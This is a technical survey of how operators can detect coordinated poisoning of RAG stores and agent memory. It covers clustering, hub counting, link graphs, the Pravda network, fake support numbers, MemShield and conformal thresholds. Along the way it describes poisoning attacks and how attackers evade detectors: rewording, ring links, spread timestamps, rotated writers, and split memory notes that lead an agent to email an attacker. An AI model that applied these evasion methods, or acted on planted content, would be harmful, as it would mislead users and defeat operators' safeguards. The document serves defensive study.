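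Raji's collection was too small to show how often the check would flag honest material. The reader who brought up Richard Stallman's interviews objected that honest documents often overlap. Larger tests support this objection, with CleanBase flagging up to 4% of honest documents. The collections in those tests were mostly encyclopedia articles, which editors try to keep from repeating one another, so a company's support pages probably overlap more.

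The same reader doubted that the check was practical, because it would have to compare each new chunk with every stored chunk. This problem is easier to solve, because a RAG system already has an index that quickly finds the texts nearest to a question. The same index can find the texts nearest to a new document, so the check takes about as much computation as one extra search per document. The reader suggested scanning for bad data continuously in the background, which would also work and would catch groups that an approximate search had missed.

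To check documents at ingestion, the operator has to store the threshold and reuse it. If the operator recalculated μ and σ after every submission, an attacker could first submit many harmless but similar documents to raise the threshold. The operator also has to act on the whole group, because removing only the newest page would leave the earlier ones in place. If planted pages arrive in January, March and June, a rule that requires three documents can't flag any of them until June, and the system will have been using the first two to answer questions for months.

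### Groups that share a claim but few words

The documents in many of these tests are easy to detect because they repeat so much wording. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) provides a public test set of campaigns that avoid this repetition. For each question, a language model wrote six passages of about 100 words that supported the same false answer in different ways. A program rejected sets whose passages overlapped too much, and a second model rejected sets in which too many passages supported only the true answer. That left 2,982 sets.

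The overlap measure was the number of distinct words or word pieces that two passages have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. Reworded passages averaged 0.32. For comparison, Lee and Kim also made sets of near-identical passages, which averaged about 1.00. They then ran several filters on the sets for 500 questions:

| Filter | Near-identical sets caught | Reworded sets caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
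|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

The word-overlap filter caught none of the reworded sets. Embeddings did much better because they reflect meaning as well as wording. A reworded passage must still address the same question and give the same false answer for the attack to work.

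The last column is a rate for pairs of passages, which makes it look lower than a rate for documents would. Suppose an honest passage has ten others on its topic. If each pair had an independent 1.8% chance of reaching the 0.95 threshold, the passage would have about a 17% chance of at least one match. At the 0.90 threshold, the chance would be about 72%. The true figures are probably lower because pairs aren't independent. Even so, a filter that flags any document with one close neighbor would flag a large share of honest ones. Requiring three documents that all match one another, as CleanBase does, would reduce that share.

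Rewording planted documents defeats the simplest filters and also makes the attack stronger, so an attacker has a reason to do it even if nobody is running a filter. Lee and Kim planted six of the ten passages that a 72-billion-parameter model received. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were near-identical and to 22.8% when they were reworded. The near-identical passages also did damage, but mostly by causing the model to decline to answer or to give some other wrong answer. Reworded passages may be more effective because they look more like independent sources.

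Attackers can also optimize their documents to be dissimilar in the detector's own embedding model. This can defeat CleanBase almost completely, but it often weakens the attack.

### Documents that match too many questions

Everything so far depends on finding a group. A document can also be suspicious by itself if it turns up for many unrelated questions. Such a document is called a hub, and an operator can find hubs by counting:

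H(d) = the number of sample questions for which document d is in the top-k

Suppose the router manufacturer has a log of 10,000 past questions and a knowledge base of 40,000 documents. If each question retrieves five documents, there are 50,000 retrievals, an average of 1.25 per document. The official page on resetting passwords might be retrieved 600 times, all for questions about passwords. A page retrieved 150 times for questions about passwords, parental controls, warranty returns and firmware is stranger, despite its lower total. Sorting the questions by topic and counting how many topics retrieve each document helps to find such pages.

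An attacker might create a hub to get one message into as many answers as possible. GASLITEing, one of the attacks Jin and colleagues tested, starts with the text the attacker wants users to see and adds a string of words optimized to match a wide range of questions. CleanBase caught all of these passages, but only because the attack planted several that resembled one another. It would have missed a single passage, though counting how often each passage is retrieved might reveal it.

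Conversely, hub detection would miss an ordinary PoisonedRAG campaign, because each poisoned document targets one question and would appear only when someone asks that question or a similar one. The two methods therefore catch different attacks, and the operator can run both on embeddings the system already has.

Hub detection also produces false alarms. A general FAQ or a glossary covers many subjects, so it should appear for many questions. Embedding spaces with hundreds of dimensions also tend to produce some hubs by accident, because a few points end up among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others. Before accepting a new document, the operator can run the logged questions against it and compare how often it appears with how often existing documents of the same type do, such as other FAQ pages.

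Another signal that doesn't require a group of documents is the relationship between a document and the question that retrieves it. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* studied attacks on medical question answering in 225 combinations of document collection, search model, question and planted information. Planted documents could carry many kinds of content, including personal information, and still be retrieved for the attacker's chosen questions. Their embeddings tended to differ from the question's embedding in a consistent way that kept the two highly similar, and the researchers based a detector on that pattern. Such a detector compares a document with a question instead of with other documents, so it could in principle catch an attack that uses a single document.

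## Tracing links between documents and websites

An attacker's documents may be connected even if they are far apart in embedding space. The attacker may have them cite one another so that they look well supported, or host them on websites that share a server, a template or a registration date.

In a cross-reference graph, each point is a document, and an arrow from A to B means that A cites or links to B. CleanBase instead builds similarity graphs, whose connections come from comparing embeddings and have no direction.

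### Building the graph

The ingestion software extracts the links from each document when it arrives. It should follow redirects and strip tracking codes, so that two addresses for the same page become one point in the graph, and ignore links in the menus and footers that a site's template puts on every page. It should also extract plain-text references, such as "see ticket 4471" in a company's knowledge base. The graph should include points for pages that aren't in the knowledge base, because they may arrive later. Since people edit pages, each arrow needs the date when the operator first saw it.

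In a second graph, each point is a whole site. One point per domain usually works for a company or newspaper, but on a publishing platform such as Medium, each account needs its own point.

For a group of n documents, an operator can then measure:

- density = links inside the group / n(n − 1)
- reciprocity = links inside the group that the other document returns / all links inside the group
- outside support = the number of long-trusted pages that link to the group

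The operator has to define "long-trusted", for example as pages that an employee has checked and that have been in the knowledge base for two years without a confirmed problem.

### Three planted pages and an honest manual

The router manufacturer's knowledge base receives three pages about resetting a password, each from a different hobby site. Each page links to the other two and to nothing else. The manufacturer also publishes a three-page manual whose pages all link to one another, and the manufacturer's support home page links to the manual's first page.

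| Measure | Planted pages | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside the group | 6 of a possible 6 | 6 of a possible 6 |
| Density | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocity | 1 | 1 |
| Long-trusted pages linking in | 0 | 1 |
| Separate sites | 3 | 1 |

The manual and the planted pages have identical link density and reciprocity, so a detector that used only those measures would flag the manual. The site graph separates the two groups because the manual becomes a single point, while the planted pages remain three points that all link to one another. Links among three apparently unrelated sites need an explanation, whereas links within one site show only that somebody organized it.

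A lack of outside links is weaker evidence of poisoning, because most legitimate new documents and websites lack them too. Few people link to a hobbyist's first page or a support ticket.

An attacker can easily change some of these measures. Adding links to Wikipedia and the official manual would make the planted pages look less isolated. Linking the pages in a ring, with A citing B, B citing C, and C citing A, would cut reciprocity from 1 to 0 and density to 0.5. A program can still find the ring by checking whether a reader could follow links from any page in the group to any other.

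Another, less obvious weakness of a ring is that at least one of its links must run from an older page to a newer one, so either somebody edited the older page or its writer knew that the newer one was coming. On a company wiki, a page that links to two others minutes before different accounts create them suggests planning but doesn't prove it, since wiki editors sometimes link to missing pages to invite colleagues to write them. For crawled pages, the order of arrival means little, because all of them may have been online for years before the crawl. An attacker can avoid such links by having each new document cite only earlier ones, as honest documents normally do.

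### What web search learned from link farms

Search engines faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. Google's PageRank scored a page by the links it received, giving more weight to links from pages with high scores. Spammers responded by building link farms, sets of pages that link to one another to raise a target page's score.

In 2004, Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed a defense in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. They started from the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. People check a small set of pages by hand, and trust flows outward from those along links:

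t(p) = 0.85 × Σ t(q)/L(q) + 0.15 × d(p)

Here t(p) is the trust of page p. The sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The term d(p) is 1 divided by the number of vetted pages if p is vetted, and 0 otherwise. Trust shrinks by 15% at each step, so pages many links away from a vetted page receive little of it. SybilRank later spread trust among accounts in much the same way.

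In the router example, if the support home page is the only vetted page and has one link to the manual and one to a repair forum, it scores 0.15. The manual's first page scores 0.17 and its other two pages score 0.13 each. All three planted pages score zero.

Now suppose the attacker posts a comment on the forum page with a link to one planted page. If the forum page has ten links in all, that planted page's score rises from zero to 0.015, and the other two rise from zero to 0.011. These scores are still only about a twelfth of the manual's. The links among the planted pages raise the scores by passing the same trust around several times. Without them, the page with the forum link would score 0.005 and the other two would stay at zero.

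Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on an index of about 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. They looked for sites whose links led to much of the web, inspected about 1,250 of them, and kept 178 as the vetted set. They then sorted a sample of sites into 20 groups by TrustRank score, and again by PageRank score. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the second PageRank group was spam.

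In *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages* (2005), Baoning Wu and Brian Davison looked for the farms themselves. For each page, their program counts the other sites that both link to it and receive links from it, and marks the page if there are at least three. It then marks any page that links to at least three marked pages, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the router example, each planted page exchanges links with only two others, so the program would miss all three. It would catch five pages that all cited one another, but not five arranged in a ring, because each would exchange links only with its two neighbors.

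Spammers also got links from legitimate pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy*, also from 2005, describes several methods. Spammers posted links in blog comments, guest books and wikis, and submitted their sites to web directories. They bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. Some built useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, so that people would link to them.

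Search engines introduced a "nofollow" label that year, which a site can attach to user-posted links to keep them from counting in rankings. An operator who builds a cross-reference graph should also leave out links with this label. In the router example, doing so would return the planted pages to zero.

Link farms matter less for an ordinary RAG system than for an assistant that answers from web search. Embedding search doesn't use links, so link farms don't raise a document's rank and an attacker may leave them out. In web search, a page has to rank in the search engine before the model can read it.

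### How investigators connected the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It is a useful test of whether metadata can connect sites that look independent, because investigators have described their method in detail. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified at least 193 sites. The sites copied all their content from Russian news agencies, social media accounts and official websites.

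VIGINUM began with one site aimed at France and found four similar ones, aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking world. All five used the same server address, page structure and outgoing links. Four of the domains were created on June 24, 2023. The German domain was older, but its site published its first article on June 23.

The template resembled that of some sites VIGINUM already knew, named after Ukrainian cities. VIGINUM searched for "ZOV", a string of letters hidden in their page code, and found 41 of these sites, with the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) as the first five. Their server addresses all began with the same three numbers. VIGINUM tried all 255 addresses in that range and found the French site at one of them. The server addresses then led to another 147 sites, some dating back to 2013.

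VIGINUM's list includes four domains aimed at two Ukrainian regions, all created on April 1, 2013, between 13:52:01 and 13:54:03. A person or a script evidently registered them in one session.

Publication times suggested automation. The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, or roughly 340 a day each. The French Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day but never more than nine times in an hour, which looks like a limit set in a program. A burst test would have detected the launch, when the German site published 1,687 articles in a day, but the high volume would soon have become the sites' normal rate.

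DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reported that archived early versions of the sites displayed the logo of Tiger Web, an agency in Russian-occupied Crimea. This supported VIGINUM's finding about who ran the sites.

A person noticed the French site first, and metadata then led from one suspicious site to 192 others. Starting from a known site is easier than finding the network among millions of unrelated sites. An operator can realistically do the same by checking whether each new site shares a server or template with one already blocked. A fixed list of domains quickly becomes outdated. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, points out in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* that the network keeps adding new ones. NewsGuard also notes that blocking every Pravda site would leave the same falsehoods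 available from the sources the network copies.

### Links to Pravda from honest pages

Trust would have been hard to calculate for this network because Wikipedia links to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links and Ukrainian-language pages had 580. Some contributors may have worked for the network, but others probably just wanted a source for a local news item. Wikipedia labels its outgoing links nofollow, so this is another case where a trust calculation should take the label into account.

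DFRLab also examined 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, that linked to Pravda sites. Most of the notes debunked a claim or pointed out the Russian connection. A link graph would count these warnings as support. Distinguishing warnings from support requires reading the text around the link, which goes beyond metadata.

### Did the network change AI answers?

The Pravda network has few human readers. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* cites an estimate of 955 unique visitors a month for the English site. This is partly why some researchers think the network's real audience is AI systems. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Output then rose, and Pulse-Z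 reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate the following month. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions, each asked four times in each of two countries, for 416 answers. Of these, 5% repeated a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site, and four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

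Much of the difference comes from the questions. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda. The other 20 answers came from questions the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no answers that cited Pravda. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly where reliable coverage is missing, which they call a data void. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claims as disinformation.

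VIGINUM had seen the same pattern in Google results in 2023. The French site came first for some very specific searches but didn't appear near the top for general ones such as "France Ukraine".

The study is small, and its explanation doesn't rule out manipulation. An attacker who understood data voids would fill them on purpose, much as PoisonedRAG's five documents work best where there are few honest ones. The total volume of a network's output is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does, and operators have the most reason to check the links of new documents on subjects that the collection barely covers.

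Both tests are from spring 2025 and the models have since been replaced, so the rates may not hold for chatbots in late 2026. *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports on a broader NewsGuard audit that found false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. That audit covered false claims from many sources, not just Pravda.

Newer campaigns may need far fewer websites. Israelinfo's *Правительство Израиля поймали на «промывании мозгов» чат-ботам*, citing the *Guardian* in August 2026, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which had no address or staff. The institute published 124 "studies" totaling 560,000 words in nine days, on a platform designed to get content cited by chatbots. They were all on one site, so a graph of links between sites would not have revealed the campaign. But the publication rate was conspicuous, and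 a public filing with the US Justice Department listed the institute as an Israeli lobbyist.

### Fake support numbers on trusted sites

In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a campaign they named Dark Sourcery, in which scammers planted false customer-service numbers for airlines, banks and travel companies where ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview would pick them up. Callers reached a professional-sounding call center that overcharged for ordinary services. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers found attacks on 374 brands, with thousands of new posts a day.

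Many of the posts were on government and university websites, the kind of sites an operator would choose as vetted starting points for TrustRank. If the link graph treats a whole domain as one point, a planted PDF inherits the university's trust as soon as it is uploaded. Giving each page its own point would probably help, because a scammer who uploads a file to a university server can't easily get the university's own pages to link to it. A file that nothing else on its site links to is worth checking, though many legitimate files that have been forgotten would also have no links.

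The researchers used more than metadata. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), their system flagged a case when an AI answer gave a wrong contact detail and the source behind it appeared to exist for deception. This check requires knowing the right number, which is feasible for 374 large companies, since they publish their numbers, but most claims in a knowledge base can't be checked this way.

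The scammers got different results from one search to the next because AI answers vary. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as not reproducible, and Google classified it as outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting program. An operator who searches its own store avoids this problem because the planted document is there whether or not the model uses it.

A similar campaign shows how to link such pages without knowing the right phone number. *Dial F for Fraud*, by the network-analysis company Graphika, describes PDFs on 14 probably hacked websites, including local government and university sites. The sites had identical favicons that didn't match their domains, and the PDFs repeated the same phone numbers. Graphika had followed one of those numbers through near-identical scams since 2016. The numbers turned up in searches for help with Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App.

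An operator can add phone numbers to the graph as points and draw a line from each document to every number it contains. A number that appears in documents about several competing companies is suspicious, whatever the companies' correct numbers are. Directories and outsourced call centers would cause some false alarms. The software must first reduce each number to plain digits, because the Dark Sourcery scammers inserted emojis and special characters to get past filters.

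Aurascape (2025), a security company, had reported a comparable airline scam the previous December. That scam also used hacked government and university sites, along with YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Posts spread across that many platforms can't be linked by a common host or registration date.

### How much a shared server proves

The clues in these investigations vary in how far they depend on content and how hard they are to avoid.

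| Clue | Example | Is it metadata? | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server address | Five Pravda sites on one server | Yes | Use large cloud hosts |
| Registration time | Four domains in about two minutes | Yes | Register domains weeks apart |
| Publication times | Never more than nine posts an hour | Yes | Add random delays |
| Template or favicon | "ZOV" in the code of 41 sites | Mostly, since it is page code | Build each site differently |
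| Outgoing links | The same Telegram channels | Yes | Vary the links |
| Repeated phone number | PDFs on 14 websites | No, but nobody has to judge its truth | Rent more numbers |
| Wrong phone number | Dark Sourcery | No | None, because the scam depends on it |

Some operations already take these precautions. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examines another Russian network, which hides its servers behind content delivery networks (services that pass traffic on for many unrelated sites) and spreads them across Google's and Amazon's clouds. DomainTools found no concentration of Russian hosting, but it did find signs of central management in how the operators set up accounts on the sites' publishing software.

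Shared hosting is also weak evidence when thousands of honest sites use the same host. The rarity weight used for shared hashtags, ln(N/n), works here too. Among 10,000 sites in a knowledge base, a server address that only five use has a weight of 7.6, while a content delivery network's address that 2,000 use has a weight of 1.6. Registration dates should be weighted the same way, because many unrelated people register domains on any given day. Registries publish these dates, but most have hidden the names of private owners since European privacy rules changed in 2018.

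Even a rare match can be innocent. A publisher that owns 40 local newspapers may run them all from one server with one template, launch several on the same day, and print the same wire stories in each. By VIGINUM's criteria, they would look much like the Pravda network. An honest chain normally names its owner on every site, so the operator can treat the 40 papers as a single source, as with the pages of the manual. Impostors have to hide the connection, so a match is more suspicious when the sites are presented as unrelated, as with accounts. Lawfare describes chatbots that failed to recognize the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as Russian propaganda fronts posing as local news.

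### Link graphs on RAG stores

No published study appears to have measured how well a graph of citations or shared hosting detects poisoning in a RAG store. Jin and colleagues, who built CleanBase, only suggest adapting the graph methods that social networks use to find fake accounts (Sybils).

A link graph is hard to test on existing data because the usual collections store passages as plain text without the original links, and attacks such as PoisonedRAG add passages that have no website behind them. A researcher could restore the links for the Wikipedia collections, since Wikipedia publishes them, and measure how often legitimate pages form tight groups. That would give the first false-positive rate. Estimating how many attacks the graph catches is harder, because the researcher would have to decide how the planted documents link to one another. That choice would affect the result, since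 the graph would easily detect pages that all cite one another but miss pages with no links.

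## Combining the signals

Honest activity can produce any of the signals described so far. Several signals together should be stronger evidence of coordinated poisoning than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on how often honest activity produces the same combination.

### How much three signals prove

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

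The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in a campaign than in honest activity. Suppose 1 in 10,000 batches of documents is poisoned, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that three signals (a burst, a shared writer and a tight cluster) each appear in 80% of campaigns and 4% of honest batches, a ratio of 20. If the signals were independent, the ratios would multiply to 8,000. A batch with all three would then have odds of 8,000 to 9,999, or a 44% chance of being poisoned.

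But a product launch produces all three signals at once. Suppose launches and similar events make up 1.7% of honest batches. Each signal can still appear in 4% of honest batches, but all three now appear together in about 1.7%, not the 0.0064% that independence implies. The combination is then only about 30 times more likely in a campaign than in an honest batch, and a batch with all three has about a 0.3% chance of being poisoned.

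| In a million batches | Independent signals | Launches produce all three |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned batches | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned batches with all three signals | 51 | 51 |
| Honest batches with all three signals | 64 | 17,000 |
| Chance that a batch with all three is poisoned | 44% | 0.3% |

One signal alone would give a chance of 0.2%, so the other two add almost nothing in the second case. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on probability estimates from language models, derives the general result that signals with a shared hidden cause are correlated, and that treating them as independent tends to produce overconfident probabilities.

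An operator can avoid this mistake by counting how often the whole combination occurs in past honest batches, instead of multiplying separate ratios. A short history is enough. If 1.7% of honest batches show all three signals, a record of 1,000 should contain about 17 such batches. The operator can then look for innocent explanations. If the company's release calendar explains nine in ten of these batches, about 1,700 unexplained honest batches per million remain, and the chance that an unexplained batch is poisoned rises to about 3%.

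### All, any or a total

A detector can require every signal, accept any one of them, or add them up. Research on social media has compared these options more thoroughly than research on knowledge bases. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of combining shared retweets, hashtags, links and other actions on two Twitter datasets. It warns that requiring accounts to coordinate in every type of action may catch only the most tightly coordinated groups. In a knowledge base, an attacker could evade such a rule by avoiding a single signal.

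Flagging a batch when any one signal appears makes evasion harder but can produce more false alarms. If three signals each appear in 4% of honest batches, this rule would flag between 4% and 12% of honest batches, depending on how much the signals overlap.

Adding everything into one total can also hide coordination. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* points out that accounts can hide in a merged network by performing many irrelevant actions, which link them to random strangers. Its method keeps each type of action in a separate layer and combines the evidence afterward. It also gives more weight to actions that happen closer together in time, instead of using one fixed time window, and it outperformed earlier methods on labeled campaigns. Mannocci and colleagues similarly found that merging the layers lost groups that the separate layers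 had revealed.

An attacker could dilute the evidence of coordination by having each account also submit a dozen harmless pages on popular subjects. This would lower the average similarity between the accounts, but their three pages about password resets would still have arrived within the same hour. A detector that scores each topic separately would preserve the evidence of that shared timing.

### MemShield

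Deshmukh and Das provide the most direct test of combined metadata with MemShield, which protects an AI agent's memory. MemShield checks each batch of saved notes the agent retrieves before the agent uses it. In the main example, a batch has four notes.

Notes are worth checking together because an attacker can split an attack across several of them. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, describe an attacker who, in three separate conversations, tells an agent that the company has two deployment environments, says that the new one is faster, and gives an address for it that the attacker controls. Each statement is plausible on its own. The researchers found that checks on individual notes suppressed many direct attacks but did not reliably stop attacks split up this way.

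In MemShield, each note carries its writer, the time of writing, and a context tag, such as the session it came from. The structural check computes three numbers for a batch:

- burst = pairs of notes written close together in time / all pairs
- writer overlap = 1 − (number of different writers / number of notes)
- context overlap = largest number of notes with the same tag / number of notes

A logistic formula then turns a weighted sum of these, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

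score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The check flags a batch if its score exceeds those of 95% of clean batches. Context overlap received the largest weight with every language model tested, followed by the burst measure.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. In three of the four retrieved notes, the answer is yes. One writer saved all three within four seconds in one session, while the fourth note is an older definition from a wiki. Three of the six pairs of notes are close in time (0.50), the four notes come from two writers (0.50), and three of the four share a tag (0.75). The score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without using a language model.

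If the structural check doesn't flag a batch, a language-model judge reads each note and estimates the probability that it is malicious. MemShield flags the batch if any probability exceeds a second threshold, and otherwise accepts it.

Deshmukh and Das tested 48 configurations (four language models, three search models and four datasets), each with 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches. They report in their abstract that MemShield caught a median of 100% of poisoned batches, compared with 30% for the judge alone, and made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. They count 12 attacks in the abstract but list two in their presentation at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

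### What MemShield's results depend on

The structural check alone caught 99% of poisoned batches on average, the same as the full system, so the judge added almost nothing to detection. With Mistral-7B, the judge gave such high probabilities to clean notes that no useful threshold existed. With Llama-70B, the judge rarely flagged anything and caught 31% of poisoned batches.

The structural check's near-perfect result may be largely due to how the researchers defined the attacks. Their threat model covers only poisoned notes that share writers, arrive in a burst and reuse a context tag, which are the three things the check measures. The researchers don't explain in the presentation how they generated this metadata, which question collections such as HotpotQA lack. If a script gave all the notes in each attack the same writer, the same session and timestamps within a few seconds of each other,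 the test mainly shows that the detector can recognize the script's output.

MemShield can also flag clean batches. Suppose a technical writer saves three notes about a new router in one session, and the agent retrieves them along with an older note by someone else. The three numbers are again 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, so the score is again 0.91, and MemShield flags the batch without consulting the judge, the only part of the system that reads the notes. An operator with many honest batches like this would probably do better to send structurally suspicious batches to the judge instead of flagging them.

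The saving in judge calls also depends on the mix of batches. The judge examines every batch that the structural check doesn't flag, so the saving equals the share of batches the check flags. Two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, which accounts for nearly all of the 67.8% saving. In a live system where almost every batch is honest, the check would flag about 5% of batches and save about 5% of the calls.

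Detection rates fall when attackers avoid the signals. In Deshmukh and Das's tests, MemShield caught 87% of poisoned batches when the attacker spread out the timestamps, 73% when the attacker rotated writers, and 47% when the attacker avoided all three signals. The judge alone averaged 38%, so it probably accounts for most of the 47%.

### Conformal calibration

MemShield sets the judge's threshold by conformal calibration, a method that limits the false-positive rate of any score without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. The operator scores n honest batches and compares each new batch with them. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the formula:

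p = (1 + number of honest batches that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The operator flags the new batch if p is no more than a chosen level α, such as 0.05. If the new batch is unpoisoned and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 batches, so the chance that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%.

With n honest batches for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 30 honest batches this is 3.2%, so the detector can flag a new batch at the 5% level only if that batch scores higher than all 30. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 honest batches.

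Deshmukh and Das use a slightly looser limit of α + 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of honest batches. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, this is about 0.082. The limit covers only the judge. The structural check is set to flag about another 5% of clean batches, so together they could flag up to about 13%. In the tests, MemShield flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average and more than 10% in 23 of the 48 configurations. With Mistral-7B it flagged 6.4%, presumably all from the structural check, since the judge's threshold was too high for it to flag anything.

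Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee is only an average over the honest samples an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this average may not help someone who has only one sample, and an unlucky one. With 30 batches and α = 0.05, about 21% of operators would have a true false-positive rate above 5%, and about 4% would have one above 10%. Deshmukh and Das recommend recalibrating with at least 200 batches.

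Bates and colleagues also show that operators can't safely multiply p-values from different batches, because they all depend on the same honest sample. When there are three times as many new batches as honest ones, Fisher's method, a common test based on such a product, raises false alarms about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the burst tests also use, still works on average.

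### When future batches differ from past ones

The guarantee assumes that future honest batches resemble past ones. If an operator calibrates during a quiet month and the company then launches a product, most honest batches from the launch might score higher than every batch in the calibration sample. The false-positive rate for those batches could be close to 100%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show a similar failure on records of Australian electricity use. They used conformal prediction to produce ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but for a long stretch the ranges contained it much less often. They propose giving each past item i a weight wᵢ, usually larger for recent items, and prove that

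loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping item i with the new item would change the data's distribution, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Weighting helps if recent items resemble the new one more than old items do.

Weighting effectively shrinks the sample, which limits how small p can be. If the latest honest batch has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, the weights add up to at most 99, so p can't fall below 1%, however long the history. Weighting also does little for the first batch of a launch, since even last week's batches look different from it. The operator could compare launches only with earlier launches, but would need at least 19 of those before the detector could flag anything at the 5% level.

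A sample of past batches may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. Bashari and colleagues found that such contamination usually makes a detector miss more attacks instead of raising more false alarms. For example, suppose 10 of 200 supposedly honest batches are undetected campaigns. A new campaign that scores below those 10 but above the 190 honest batches has p = 11/201, or 5.5%, so a test at the 5% level misses it.

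Bashari and colleagues recommend checking the highest-scoring batches by hand and removing only those that prove to be bad. For a knowledge base, that means keeping the honest product launches in the sample. Deleting every high-scoring batch also removes honest ones and pushes the false-positive rate above its limit.

### A detector that failed on honest activity

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, first released June 2026) shows how much a detector's apparent accuracy can depend on the honest examples. It studies an attack in which a poisoned document gets an agent to save a false rule about where to send information. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and emails the attacker. Leong's detector uses only the log of the agent's actions, including their order and number, not the contents of notes or emails.

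The simplest rule flags any session in which the agent retrieves a note before sending an email. In 2,520 sessions with poisoned memory, this rule flagged 98% of the 1,919 successful attacks and only 7% of the 601 sessions in which the attack failed. A classifier with 19 features did slightly better. But the sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of those features, and a lookup table that stored the usual outcome for each combination did just as well.

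None of those sessions was ordinary work. When Leong tested 4,160 honest sessions across 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% of them when looking up notes was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. An assistant that looks up a meeting time and emails it to the team performs the same actions as an agent under attack. The pattern is therefore at most four times as likely in a successful attack as in honest work. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the flagged sessions would be attacks, with about 25 false alarms for each one.

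Leong then added a second signal, whether the email was going outside the organization. In the first test, the two signals together separated attacks from legitimate work perfectly, but only because every legitimate email was internal. In a new test, agents sent 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, and the two signals together flagged 58 of them (45%). Even if the pair caught every attack, it would be only about 2.2 times as likely to flag an attack as a legitimate outside email.

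The detector also depends on what the system logs. When the agent had to request the note, the classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks in one test. When the software inserted the note automatically, without logging an action by the agent, the classifier flagged none of 57. Operators can close this gap by logging automatic retrievals too, but that wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

An earlier version of the paper recommended filtering by action pattern before checking recipients. Leong has withdrawn that advice and now suggests that a workable detector would have to examine what the email contains or why the agent is sending it, but has not tested such a detector.

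## Setting the alarm threshold and handling flagged documents

The operator of a detector that scores groups of documents has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm and what to do with the flagged documents. Both decisions depend on how rare poisoning is. If it is rare enough, almost all alarms will be false, even if the detector wrongly flags only 2% of legitimate documents.

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are in fact poisoned:

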